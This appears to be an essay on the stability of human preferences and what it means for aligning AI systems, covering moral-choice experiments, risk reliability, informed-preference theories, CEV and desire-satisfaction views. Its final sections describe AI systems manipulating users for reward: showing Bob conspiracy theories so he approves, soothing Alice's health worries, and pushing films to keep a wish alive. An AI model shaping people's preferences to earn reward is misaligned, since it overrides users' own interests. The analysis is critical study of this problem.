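In the earlier example, Ana picks writing 88% of the time when she chooses a day ahead, and she browses on 73% of evenings. If C contains only different days, and she always chooses a day ahead, her preference for writing passes an 80% threshold. If C contains only different evenings, and she always chooses at eight o'clock, her preference for browsing passes a 70% threshold. Each preference is fairly stable over one set of changes, but neither survives a change in when she chooses.

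A preference survives time if the person ranks the options the same way a month later, provided nothing relevant has changed. It survives changes in wording and mood if she ranks them the same way however they are described, and whether she is cheerful or tired. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how much wording can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% of another group preferred the gamble.

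Information is different, because a preference that depends on a mistake ought to change when the mistake is corrected. The shopper who mistook anchovies for tuna should put the can back when he reads the label. Designers would usually want the preference he would have after reading all the labels, but they can't observe it, so they have to predict it.

A person's answers can also change when nothing about her has changed. If she picks one option with probability p each time, two of her answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For Ana's choices a day ahead, this is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, even though her utilities stay the same. A researcher who sees people change their answers therefore has to work out how much of the change is noise.

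### Asking the same moral question again

Developers who train AI systems on people's moral judgements usually ask each person a question only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would give the same answers again. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants read about pairs of imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Each session had 60 questions, six of which were repeated in every session. The researchers changed the order of the details and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated questions harder to recognise, so the study tested whether answers survived the combination of a delay and a new layout.

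Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked people to choose between the same two patients, and measured stability as how often a person made their more frequent choice, which can't be less than 50%. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, stability was at least 99% on three questions where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on three that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six questions.

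Close calls explain the changes better than carelessness does. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and used the weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the divisive questions, people's answers tended to be less stable when this gap was smaller. People do not seem to have been careless. On one of the divisive questions, they took 13.7 seconds on average over the answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. They could also go back after choosing, and did so less than 2% of the time.

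Noise alone could produce results like these. Under the formula for noisy choice, someone whose utilities for two options differ by 2 gives her less usual answer 12% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 5 gives it less than 1% of the time, though neither person's preference has changed. To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. But when the researchers simulated someone who always followed the same rule, the models of her sessions agreed on only 89%. So about half of the apparent change within a person would have shown up even if she had not changed.

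Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* with more people and eight details for each patient. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. People changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and again changed them more often when they found the choice hard. Models of the same person also agreed less when more time had passed between that person's sessions, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). If people had been answering at random around a fixed preference, the length of the gap should have made no difference, so this is some evidence that a few of them really changed how they decided.

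These changes affected AI models trained on the answers. Keswani and colleagues divided the participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did. For the most unstable group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training. Better models could not remove all these errors, since even a system that knew Ana's utilities exactly would wrongly predict 12% of her choices a day ahead.

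Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore illegitimate ones, such as those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. The two are hard to tell apart. Over the sessions, the people with the most stable answers came to rely on fewer details about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have grown tired of reading, which would favor their earlier ones. Both explanations fit the same choices, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. That would help, although a tired participant may sincerely say that only two details matter.

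In both experiments, members of the public answered questions about imaginary patients, and neither experiment lasted more than about two weeks. The results show that one answer to a difficult moral question is weak evidence of what a person would say a few days later, but they can't show how far that person's views would move over ten years.

### Attitudes and habits over years

Longer records exist for people's willingness to take risks, which affects how a system should rank gambles on their behalf. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people who had answered the same questions or done the same tasks at least twice. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that does not come from random error.

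| What researchers measured | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| How willing people say they are to take risks | 0.61 |
| How often people say they do risky things | 0.60 |
| Choices in tasks, such as picking between lotteries | 0.25 |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) describes a common standard by which two rounds of a measure, taken a week or two apart, should correlate at about 0.8. All three averages fall well short. The low figure for tasks is a problem for any system that relies on revealed preference, because about three-quarters of the differences between people in a typical task are error. Asking someone how she feels about risk would give a steadier answer than watching her choose a lottery ticket. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest this may be partly because she can draw on her memory of many past occasions.

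These figures compare people with one another, so they don't show whether any one person's preference stayed the same. If a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation between the two rounds would be perfect, even though everyone had changed. The kidney experiments avoid this problem because they compare each person's answers with her own earlier ones.

The measures also hardly agree with each other. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs, and around 0.1 or lower between different types of measure. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so noise is not the main reason they disagree. People may have no general attitude to risk for a system to find. If so, a designer should ask whether a particular ranking, such as one savings plan above another, is stable, and should not assume that someone who is consistently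 cautious with money will be cautious on a ski slope.

The most stable measure in these results was how much people smoke, with a reliability of 0.91, yet many smokers want to stop. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that reports of risky behaviour can reflect addiction and opportunity as well as a taste for risk. A habit can therefore outlast most attitudes even if the person doesn't want to keep it.

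### Lasting wants and passing ones

Akrasia can last as long as a smoking habit. Suppose Ana's present bias never changes and she puts off writing for forty years. On most evenings she browses, but when she chooses a day ahead she picks writing. A system that requires preferences to last will accept both. Freeman therefore needed his separate argument that akrasia is a failure of purposeful action, because his stability requirement would not have excluded a lifelong procrastinator's lapses.

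Some wants last because people have given up on anything better. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. In the 1980s the social theorist Jon Elster compared them to Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who have lived in poverty, or under someone else's control, for so long that they have taught themselves to want very little. He cited a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The survey was about health, not preferences, but a system that waited for people to express a want would similarly underestimate how badly off the widows were, and it could satisfy the few wants they did express by doing very little.

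Adaptation is not always suspect. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to care more about music than sport, and few people would deny that her love of music is real. Elster thought it mattered how the change came about. The fox's opinion of the grapes he can't reach changes without his noticing, whereas someone who deliberately learns to value what she can have has shaped her own character. He also suggested that a sour-grapes preference tends to reverse when the person's options change back, while what people learn from experience tends to stay with them.

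This suggests that the set C should also include changes in what is available to a person. A woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may have said for forty years that she has no wish to read. If she would join a class as soon as one opened in her village, her preference has lasted for decades but would not survive having the opportunity to learn. The test is hard to apply in advance, and a system that opens the class may create the wish to attend it, which is a separate problem. Even if she still says no, someone might think she deserved the chance as a child, but that is a judgement about justice that facts about the stability of her preferences cannot settle.

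Other wants are brief but seem real. Suppose a man has not spoken to his brother for ten years. One evening he hears a song they used to play together and badly wants to ring him, but by morning the old resentment is back. The song may have made him sentimental, but it may also have reminded him of something true about his brother that he usually avoids thinking about. If he would want to be reconciled whenever he thought calmly about their whole history, the wish survives reflection even though it was gone by morning. A system that waited a week before acting on any new want would never help him make the call.

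A man who wants to resign during an argument with his manager also has a wish that may be gone by morning, and he would probably be grateful for a delay. The two cases differ partly in how much harm a mistake would do, since an awkward phone call does little and a resignation may be impossible to take back. How long a system should wait to see whether a preference lasts therefore depends on the risk of acting on it, and a single waiting period would be wrong for one of these men.

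Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences. They object that a utility function, as a bare ranking, records an addiction, a fad and a deeply held value in the same way. The brother's wish and the smoker's habit show that "enduring" can't just mean long-lasting. Edelman and colleagues seem to agree, because they want to separate changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation.

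### What a person would want if she knew more

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. He defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. This is what "informed preference" usually means.

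Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. The marriage would not benefit her. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of informed preferences to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it has some link to what moves her, and that what would move her if she understood the facts is a better guide than what moves her when she is mistaken.

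Ana has the relevant facts, and her reasoning at noon is sound. Only Harsanyi's requirement about state of mind could rule out her preference for browsing, and only if someone has decided that being tired and tempted at eight in the evening is the wrong state of mind. Edelman and colleagues make this complaint about informed preferences in general. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what counts as full information or good conditions for choosing, so the designer has to get that standard elsewhere.

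Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation of what is best for society, even if they were true preferences that would survive full information. His rule would exclude Ben's wish to see a neighbour humiliated, even though Ben really has it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt offered a more definite procedure in 1979, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they could affect what she wants. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment. He expected the treatment to weaken desires that came from false beliefs, other people's attitudes, untypical experiences or early deprivation. Someone who grew up poor, for instance, may go on hoarding money long after he has enough. Here deprivation has made a person want too much,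 which is the reverse of Sen's worry.

Ana could try a version of Brandt's procedure by picturing her supervisor's face and the empty chapter every evening at eight, before she opens the video app. Her desire to browse might fade, and then Brandt's test would give the answer most people expect. But after a month, her desires to browse and to write might both be just as strong as before. The procedure removes desires that depend on ignorance or inattention, but it does not weigh the remaining ones against each other.

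It is also unclear whose desires the procedure reveals. A fully informed Ana would never want to look anything up, but libraries are still useful to the actual Ana. Peter Railton's solution was to ask what the informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views, because they treat the improved version of a person as an adviser to the actual one.

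### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a version of this idea as the initial goal of an AI far more intelligent than people. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would extend this reasoning to all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where the results agreed.

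Extrapolation can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky introduced three terms for judging its results.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Not wanting the banana if you get it, and complaining if you don't |
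| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to your present self | A wish that you would accept only after years of education |

Spread and distance fit the definition of stability given above. A wish with a lot of spread does not survive a switch between reasonable ways of extrapolating it. Distance measures how much the person has to change before the wish appears. Muddle depends on which option the person gets, so it belongs with the question of whether a want survives being satisfied.

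Yudkowsky also describes a case in which Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that could examine Fred's mind would find that he actually hates Steve and has made up the explanation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who does not hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The argument depends on Fred's wish to be a better person, so it would not apply to Ben, who does not want to lose his spite. The AI might still refuse to help Ben because what he wants conflicts with nearly everyone else's volition.

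Ana's case requires much less extrapolation, because at noon she already says that she would rather spend the evening writing. If she is akratic in the strict sense, she would agree even at eight o'clock, with a video playing. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should extrapolate no further than about this, because people are bad at predicting what others would want after more reflection and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. He would let an AI go further, but it should be more cautious about what it does than about what it prevents. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the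 question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

A weighted average picks the action with the highest value of U, however small its lead, even if most of the utilities behind it would look different a week later. Yudkowsky's scheme is more cautious. In it, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel out a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and the AI would then do nothing. He had not settled the details. Later in his essay he worried that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt, and he no longer treated these rules as a fixed part of the AI's starting design.

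### Which ideal self to ask

All these proposals assume there is a fact about what Ana would want after enough information and reflection. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. To advise Ana on whether to become an academic or run a mountain hostel, her informed self must know what each life would be like for her. Gwern Branwen's outline of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, considers three ways she might find out. She could learn about the lives without living them, but then she may miss what only experience can teach. She could live one after the other, but memories of the first would change the second. After years in universities, for example, she couldn't experience the hostel as someone who had never left the mountains would. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her separate verdicts might conflict,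 with no obvious way to combine them.

Sobel's deeper point, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Ana may treasure a quiet evening because she has few of them, and an adviser with unlimited time and memory might not understand why it matters. Sobel even suggested that such an adviser might find ordinary human life so poor that it would wish the person it advises dead.

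Rosati questions the adviser's authority. What someone can appreciate depends on her character, and no single character could appreciate every life Ana might lead. For example, a timid person and a reckless one learn different things from the same climb. To appreciate every life, the adviser would have to change so much that she might no longer resemble Ana, and Ana could reasonably ask why this stranger's opinions should decide what is good for her. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar point with a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief, and a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical game. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the scientist knows, he might come to share the curiosity, but it is unclear whether that would reveal anything about what he wants now.

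Several replies to Sobel lower the standard that the adviser has to meet. Branwen notes that Sobel's argument requires a procedure that never makes mistakes. Hardly any moral theory could provide one, and people routinely make useful judgements without one. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Branwen summarises, compares the task to ranking flavours of ice cream, which people do roughly but well enough. A commenter under Branwen's outline adds that some lives may not be comparable, much as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. This is reasonable as a claim about what is good for Ana, but a machine that has to choose between two actions also needs a rule for unclear cases, such as Yudkowsky's rule that it should ask or stop.

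Yudkowsky replied to Sobel in the comments under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He denied that an adviser should take on the desires of each life it considers. An AI should know that he would think heroin a wonderful idea if he became addicted to it, he argued, but it should not count that craving as a reason to supply the drug. The adviser should judge possible lives by the person's present values, including how much she cares about satisfying desires she may have later. This answer deals with the heroin case but helps less with Sen's widows, because their present values are what is in doubt.

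He thought the idea of an adviser who wishes its original dead came from a known bias. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, so an adviser with human reactions would see Ana's life as a terrible fall from its own. An adviser that did not measure outcomes against its own position would see each improvement in her life as a gain. Another commenter pointed out that if an adviser thought her life too limited, it would be more sensible for it to recommend improving her life.

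The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different worry, that idealising a person can produce many sets of values and that nothing determines which is right. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light between tiny mirrors, admits that it can't explain why, and warns that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would have these values if he went through the process that created it. He asks whether the being has seen something precious that he can't see, or has become an alien with some of his memories.

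A less exotic case has the same structure. An altruist hears that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, turns most of its readers into egoists and would convert him too. He would now call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say it had opened his eyes. Full information presumably includes the novel, so appealing to it does not help him decide whether to trust the person he would become. If he uses his present attitudes to choose a procedure for idealising them, he may be confused or mistaken about procedures as well. Using his idealised attitudes instead would be circular, because he needs a procedure to find out what they are.

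David Enoch, in a passage that Branwen quotes, asks why anyone who thinks a person's attitudes determine what is good for her should want to improve those attitudes first. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. The example of the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart suggests an answer. She wants a happy marriage with a man she has misjudged, and learning about him would give her a more accurate view of that marriage without changing her standards. This answer supports correcting factual mistakes, but not vastly expanding her brain.

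Carlsmith accepts that different procedures might agree, and that some disagreement may be tolerable if they don't. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. A system could therefore take C to be a set of reasonable procedures and act only on rankings that all of them produce. This is the strict definition of stability again, and under it the system will often have no ranking to act on. A commenter in an online discussion titled *CEV* observes that agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate, since people's ideas of who they wish to be vary far more than their wishes about everyday life.

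*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes to handle the remaining disagreement by simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, voting and trading with one another. One reader asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it settles how to compare different people's interests. A scientist-Ana and a hostel-keeper-Ana would need a common scale for their preferences, just as Ana and Ben do. Simulating these versions in enough detail might also create people with interests of their own, which is why Yudkowsky wants the models to be abstract.

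Carlsmith treats the idealised versions of a person as advisers whom she may listen to or ignore. He would trust a version of himself that had only seen more of the world, but he would trust it less as it became harder to understand. Even if every procedure led to the same ideal self, he thinks he could still reject what it valued. Ana might say the same if a system predicted that, after a thousand years of reflection, she would give up the thesis and take up beekeeping. Her agreement after the system had changed her would not be enough reason for it to act on that prediction against her wishes.

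## Still wanting it on delivery

In the beekeeping example, the system would act on a preference that Ana does not have yet. It could also act on one that she no longer has. Freeman wanted to exclude this second mistake, so he required that whatever the system gives a person as her preference be something she will still want when she gets it. Suppose she prefers x to y at time s, which is now, and the system could deliver x at a later time t. It should do so only if

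x ≻ₛ y, and x ≻ₜ y given that she gets x

where ≻ₛ and ≻ₜ stand for her rankings at the two times.

The man who wanted a sports car for two decades meets the first half of this condition but not the second. Someone who asks for a glass of water meets both, even though she will have forgotten the water an hour later. A preference only has to last until delivery or, for something like a year's subscription, for as long as the person has it.

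The words "given that she gets x" matter because getting something can change what a person wants. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Four patterns are possible.

| If she marries, she will prefer | If she stays single, she will prefer | What she will still want once she has it |
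|---|---|---|
| Being married | Being married | Marriage |
| Being single | Being single | Single life |
| Being married | Being single | Either |
| Being single | Being married | Neither |

The last row is Bykvist's case, an extreme form of what Yudkowsky called muddle. A system that acts only on preferences that meet the condition will do nothing for her, so she will stay single, which she won't want either. In the third row she will be content whatever happens, so the condition doesn't help her choose.

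### Concurrence

Some philosophers arrived at a similar condition by asking what makes a person's life go well. According to desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Richard Brandt once defended such a theory but gave it up because desires change. He imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, hardly anyone would think the ride would do him good.

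In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) describes a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, until his taste changes to easy listening a week beforehand. If we add up the years of wanting, rock and roll comes out far ahead, but playing it would force on him something he no longer wants. Counting only what people want at present doesn't work either. If someone wants to play pushpin, a children's game, today but will want poetry from tomorrow until he dies, a permanent supply of pushpin would do him little good.

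Brandt concluded that no desire theory could deal with such cases. Heathwood's solution is to count a desire as satisfied only if the person has it at the same time as she gets its object. Philosophers call this concurrence. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Heathwood gives the example of wanting fame today and getting it tomorrow, after the wish has gone. That desire was never satisfied. A satisfied desire does more good the stronger it is while its holder is getting the thing, and the longer the wanting and the getting overlap. The years of waiting beforehand add nothing. If time runs in short steps, a person's welfare is

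W = Σ (strength of the desire for p at t) × (+1 if p is true at t, −1 if it is not)

where the sum runs over all times t and over everything p that she wants for its own sake at t. Suppose the man at the party wants easy listening with a strength of 5 for three hours. Playing it adds 15 to his welfare, playing rock and roll instead subtracts 15, and his decades of wanting rock and roll don't enter the sum.

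Heathwood's requirement concerns what benefits people, whereas Freeman's is a rule for a machine that must decide before the thing arrives, and so has to predict what the person will want. The machine could make fewer errors by asking her again just before delivery, which would have prevented the mistake with the sports car. But some desires disappear only once the person has the thing. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared the objects of such desires to Dead Sea apples, which turn to "dust and ashes in the eating". Heathwood thinks that many wants created by advertising are like this.

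### Whether an abandoned wish still counts

Other desire theorists think that satisfying a wish can benefit someone who has given it up. If they are right, Freeman's system would sometimes withhold a benefit. Choo's *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) compares their views using two cases. Gary loves Japanese culture at 21 and wants to live in Japan one day. By 30 he is indifferent to the idea, and then his employer posts him there for two years. Helen sang karaoke as a student without caring whether she sang well. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then, and she did.

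| View | Does Gary benefit? | Does Helen benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Dale Dorsey: people benefit when they have the desire | Yes, at 21 | Yes, at 50 |
| Eden Lin: people benefit at the time of the desire or of its object, whichever is later | Yes, at 30 | Yes, at 50 |
| Heathwood: people benefit only when the two coincide | No | No |
| Choo: people benefit when they have the desire, but not if its object comes after the desire has gone | No | Yes, at 50 |

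Dorsey and Lin each rely on a plausible principle. Dorsey holds that nothing can benefit a person at a time when she doesn't want it, because something she is indifferent to can't be good for her. Lin holds that nobody receives a benefit until all the conditions for it are in place. Gary's wish comes true only at 30, so Lin's principle rules out a benefit at 21. He no longer has the wish at 30, so Dorsey's principle rules out a benefit then. Anyone who accepts both principles must conclude that living in Japan does not benefit Gary. Choo and Heathwood disagree only about wishes concerning the past, which a machine can do little about, so both support Freeman's condition for wishes about the future.

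Dorsey gives a harder case of his own in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013). In 2010, someone wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 the desire turns into an aversion, but others force him to climb anyway. On Dorsey's view, the climb can still have been good for him in 2010, even though he hates it when it happens.

Forrester argues against this view in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* with a case adapted here to Ana. One week she wants a quiet room and has only a video service. The next week she wants the video service, but the system has replaced it with the room. She has each thing at some time, so by Dorsey's standard she benefits in both weeks, yet she never has either one while she wants it. The argument works only if she wants the room in general. If she wants it specifically this week, her desire is never satisfied, and Dorsey's view gives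 the same result as Heathwood's. Forrester also argues that the size of a benefit at any time should match the strength of the desire then. Gary's desire has no strength at 30, which counts against Lin's view. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* also objects that Lin's view gives implausible answers about how much people benefit.

Many wishes about the future come with an unspoken condition. At 21, Gary probably wants to live in Japan only if he will still like the idea when he goes. A system that read him correctly would need no separate rule to stop it from sending him after he had lost interest. But Choo points out that some wishes have no such condition. A man who loves his wife may want to look after her in old age whether or not he will feel like it then. If he stopped caring and the system dropped his wish for that reason, it would be doing what he had hoped to prevent.

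### Wills and Ulysses contracts

Forrester sees it as an advantage of concurrence that it rules out benefits after death, since nobody exists then to receive them. But the dead don't want anything, so if Freeman's system applied its condition literally, it would ignore every will.

Part of the answer is that wills matter to people who are still alive. Suppose Ben wants his house to go to his sister. He would be unhappy to learn that the system disregards wills. The theory Heathwood came to prefer in 2006 allows for this, because it holds that people benefit from believing they will get what they want. But if only the belief matters, the system could promise Ben that it will respect his will and then give the house to someone else. Most people would say this wrongs him.

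A better answer distinguishes dying from changing one's mind. Gary gave up his wish to live in Japan, but Ben never gave up his wish about the house. The system could act on a preference unless the person has abandoned it by the time of delivery. This version treats the sports car as before and honours wills. Because the condition no longer depends on what benefits the person at delivery, its defenders need another reason to honour wills, such as respect for people's decisions about what is theirs.

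In a Ulysses contract, a person binds her later self. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a modern example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger.

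If we apply Freeman's condition to the refusal itself, Alice gets her burger, because she doesn't want the refusal when it comes. Similarly, if Ana asks the system to lock the video service until Friday, the system would unlock it at eight on Wednesday evening, because she won't want the lock then. Freeman introduced the condition alongside his worry about akrasia, but applied this way, it would make the system act on the lapses he wanted it to exclude.

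Heathwood counts only what people want for its own sake, which offers a way around this problem. Ana wants the lock only as a means to a finished chapter, so the condition should apply to the chapter, which she will want when it is done. Heathwood treats a weak-willed dental patient in the same way. Skipping the appointment gives the patient what he wants that afternoon, but the later toothache frustrates many more of his desires, so he is worse off on balance.

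However, this reasoning would also justify locking the service if Ana had never asked. Her request gives the system permission, which the welfare sum leaves out. It also matters what she thinks on Wednesday. If she is akratic in the strict sense, she still thinks the lock is a good idea while she is cursing it, so her judgement meets the condition even though her inclination does not. If she has changed her mind, earlier Ana and later Ana disagree, and concurrence favours later Ana only because she is the one present at delivery.

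### People mispredict what they will like

People cannot reliably say what they will want later. In 2000 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson introduced the word "miswanting" for wanting something that you will not like when you get it. They argued that people often imagine the wrong version of an event and underestimate how quickly they will get used to both good and bad outcomes.

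Gilbert and Jane Ebert tested one such error in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Students in a photography course each made prints of two pictures they cared about, then kept one and handed over the other. Some had to decide for good, while others could swap within the next few days. Those who couldn't swap later reported liking their print more. Gilbert and Ebert suggested that people make the best of a choice once they are stuck with it. Students who only predicted their feelings expected the chance to swap to make little difference. When a new group could choose either version of the course, about two-thirds picked the one that allowed swapping, even though people had ended up less pleased in that version.

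Liking and wanting can differ, however. A student may like her print less because she can swap it and still want to keep that freedom. In that case she has miswanted in Gilbert and Wilson's sense, but she meets Freeman's condition. A 1990 experiment by Itamar Simonson is more relevant to that condition because it compared choices made in advance with choices made on the day. Students chose one of several snacks for each of three weekly classes. Of those who chose all three at the start, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with only 9% of those who chose each week. Many of those who chose in advance must therefore have received a snack they would not have picked that day.

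A system with records of millions of people could correct for such errors. It could tell a student that most people who order three different snacks wish they had ordered their favourite each time. But the same records would show what keeps people wanting what they have.

### Passing the test by changing the person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit offers the reader an injection of an addictive drug. From then on she will wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure, and the desire is painful only if she has to wait more than an hour. Parfit guarantees her a lifetime's supply, so she never waits that long and always gets the dose while she still wants it. If the desire has a strength of 10 and each daily dose satisfies it for one step of time, Heathwood's formula adds 3,650 to her welfare each year, yet almost nobody would accept the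 offer.

Freeman's condition rightly rules out the first injection, because the reader doesn't want it now. Once she is addicted, it reasonably allows the system to supply the drug, since refusing would only hurt her. But it gives no reason to object if someone else addicts her and the system then takes over the supply. Parfit himself suggested counting only desires about a person's whole life or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, however reliable the supply. Ana might likewise prefer a life with a finished thesis. This works only if nobody changes these larger desires too.

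Heathwood accepts that a desire can be worth satisfying even if someone else created it for their own purposes. He imagines watching late-night advertisements until he badly wants a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. If the device arrives and he stays pleased with it, he says, he is better off, unless he couldn't afford it. He thinks denying this would be paternalistic. His view is reasonable for one person and one product, but it is harder to accept if the AI system that creates the desires also decides what everyone gets.

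Such a machine could meet Freeman's condition without creating a new desire. Suppose it predicts that the man will lose interest in driving before his sports car arrives. It could cancel the car, as Freeman intended. Or it could send him films about motor racing until delivery, so that he still wants the car when it comes. Both halves of the condition would then hold. A system that gets credit for satisfying preferences would have a reason to choose the films.

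In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, her assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### Which version of a person to satisfy

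To analyse cases like this, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model from reinforcement learning. Usually the reward function R(s, a, s′), where the action a leads from situation s to situation s′, is fixed. In their version it depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change both the situation and θ:

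(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), with reward R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Someone has to decide which θ goes into R. The decision makes no difference if every θ the person could have favours the same policy. Otherwise, the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and wouldn't want to even if he became a believer. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a believer and is glad to see more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, his total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

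Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for one-way changes like this, where a person can move from one state to another but not back. A system that adds up ratings as they come will bring about the change if the best average reward in the new state is higher than the best without the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. This holds however large the initial loss of reward, because the later gains eventually exceed it.

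Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. A user may enjoy clickbait at the time and then lose trust in everything the service recommends. A system that plans only for the next click will keep serving clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead will account for the lost trust and stop.

They then compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
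|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | The system may stop her from changing her mind, or lead her into a life she will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her to develop better preferences, and may still influence her badly |
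| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each step, as long as her preferences develop as they would have without the system | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, one step ahead | The system still serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers consider correct | The designers must justify their choice, and the system may still lead her away from that version |
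| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

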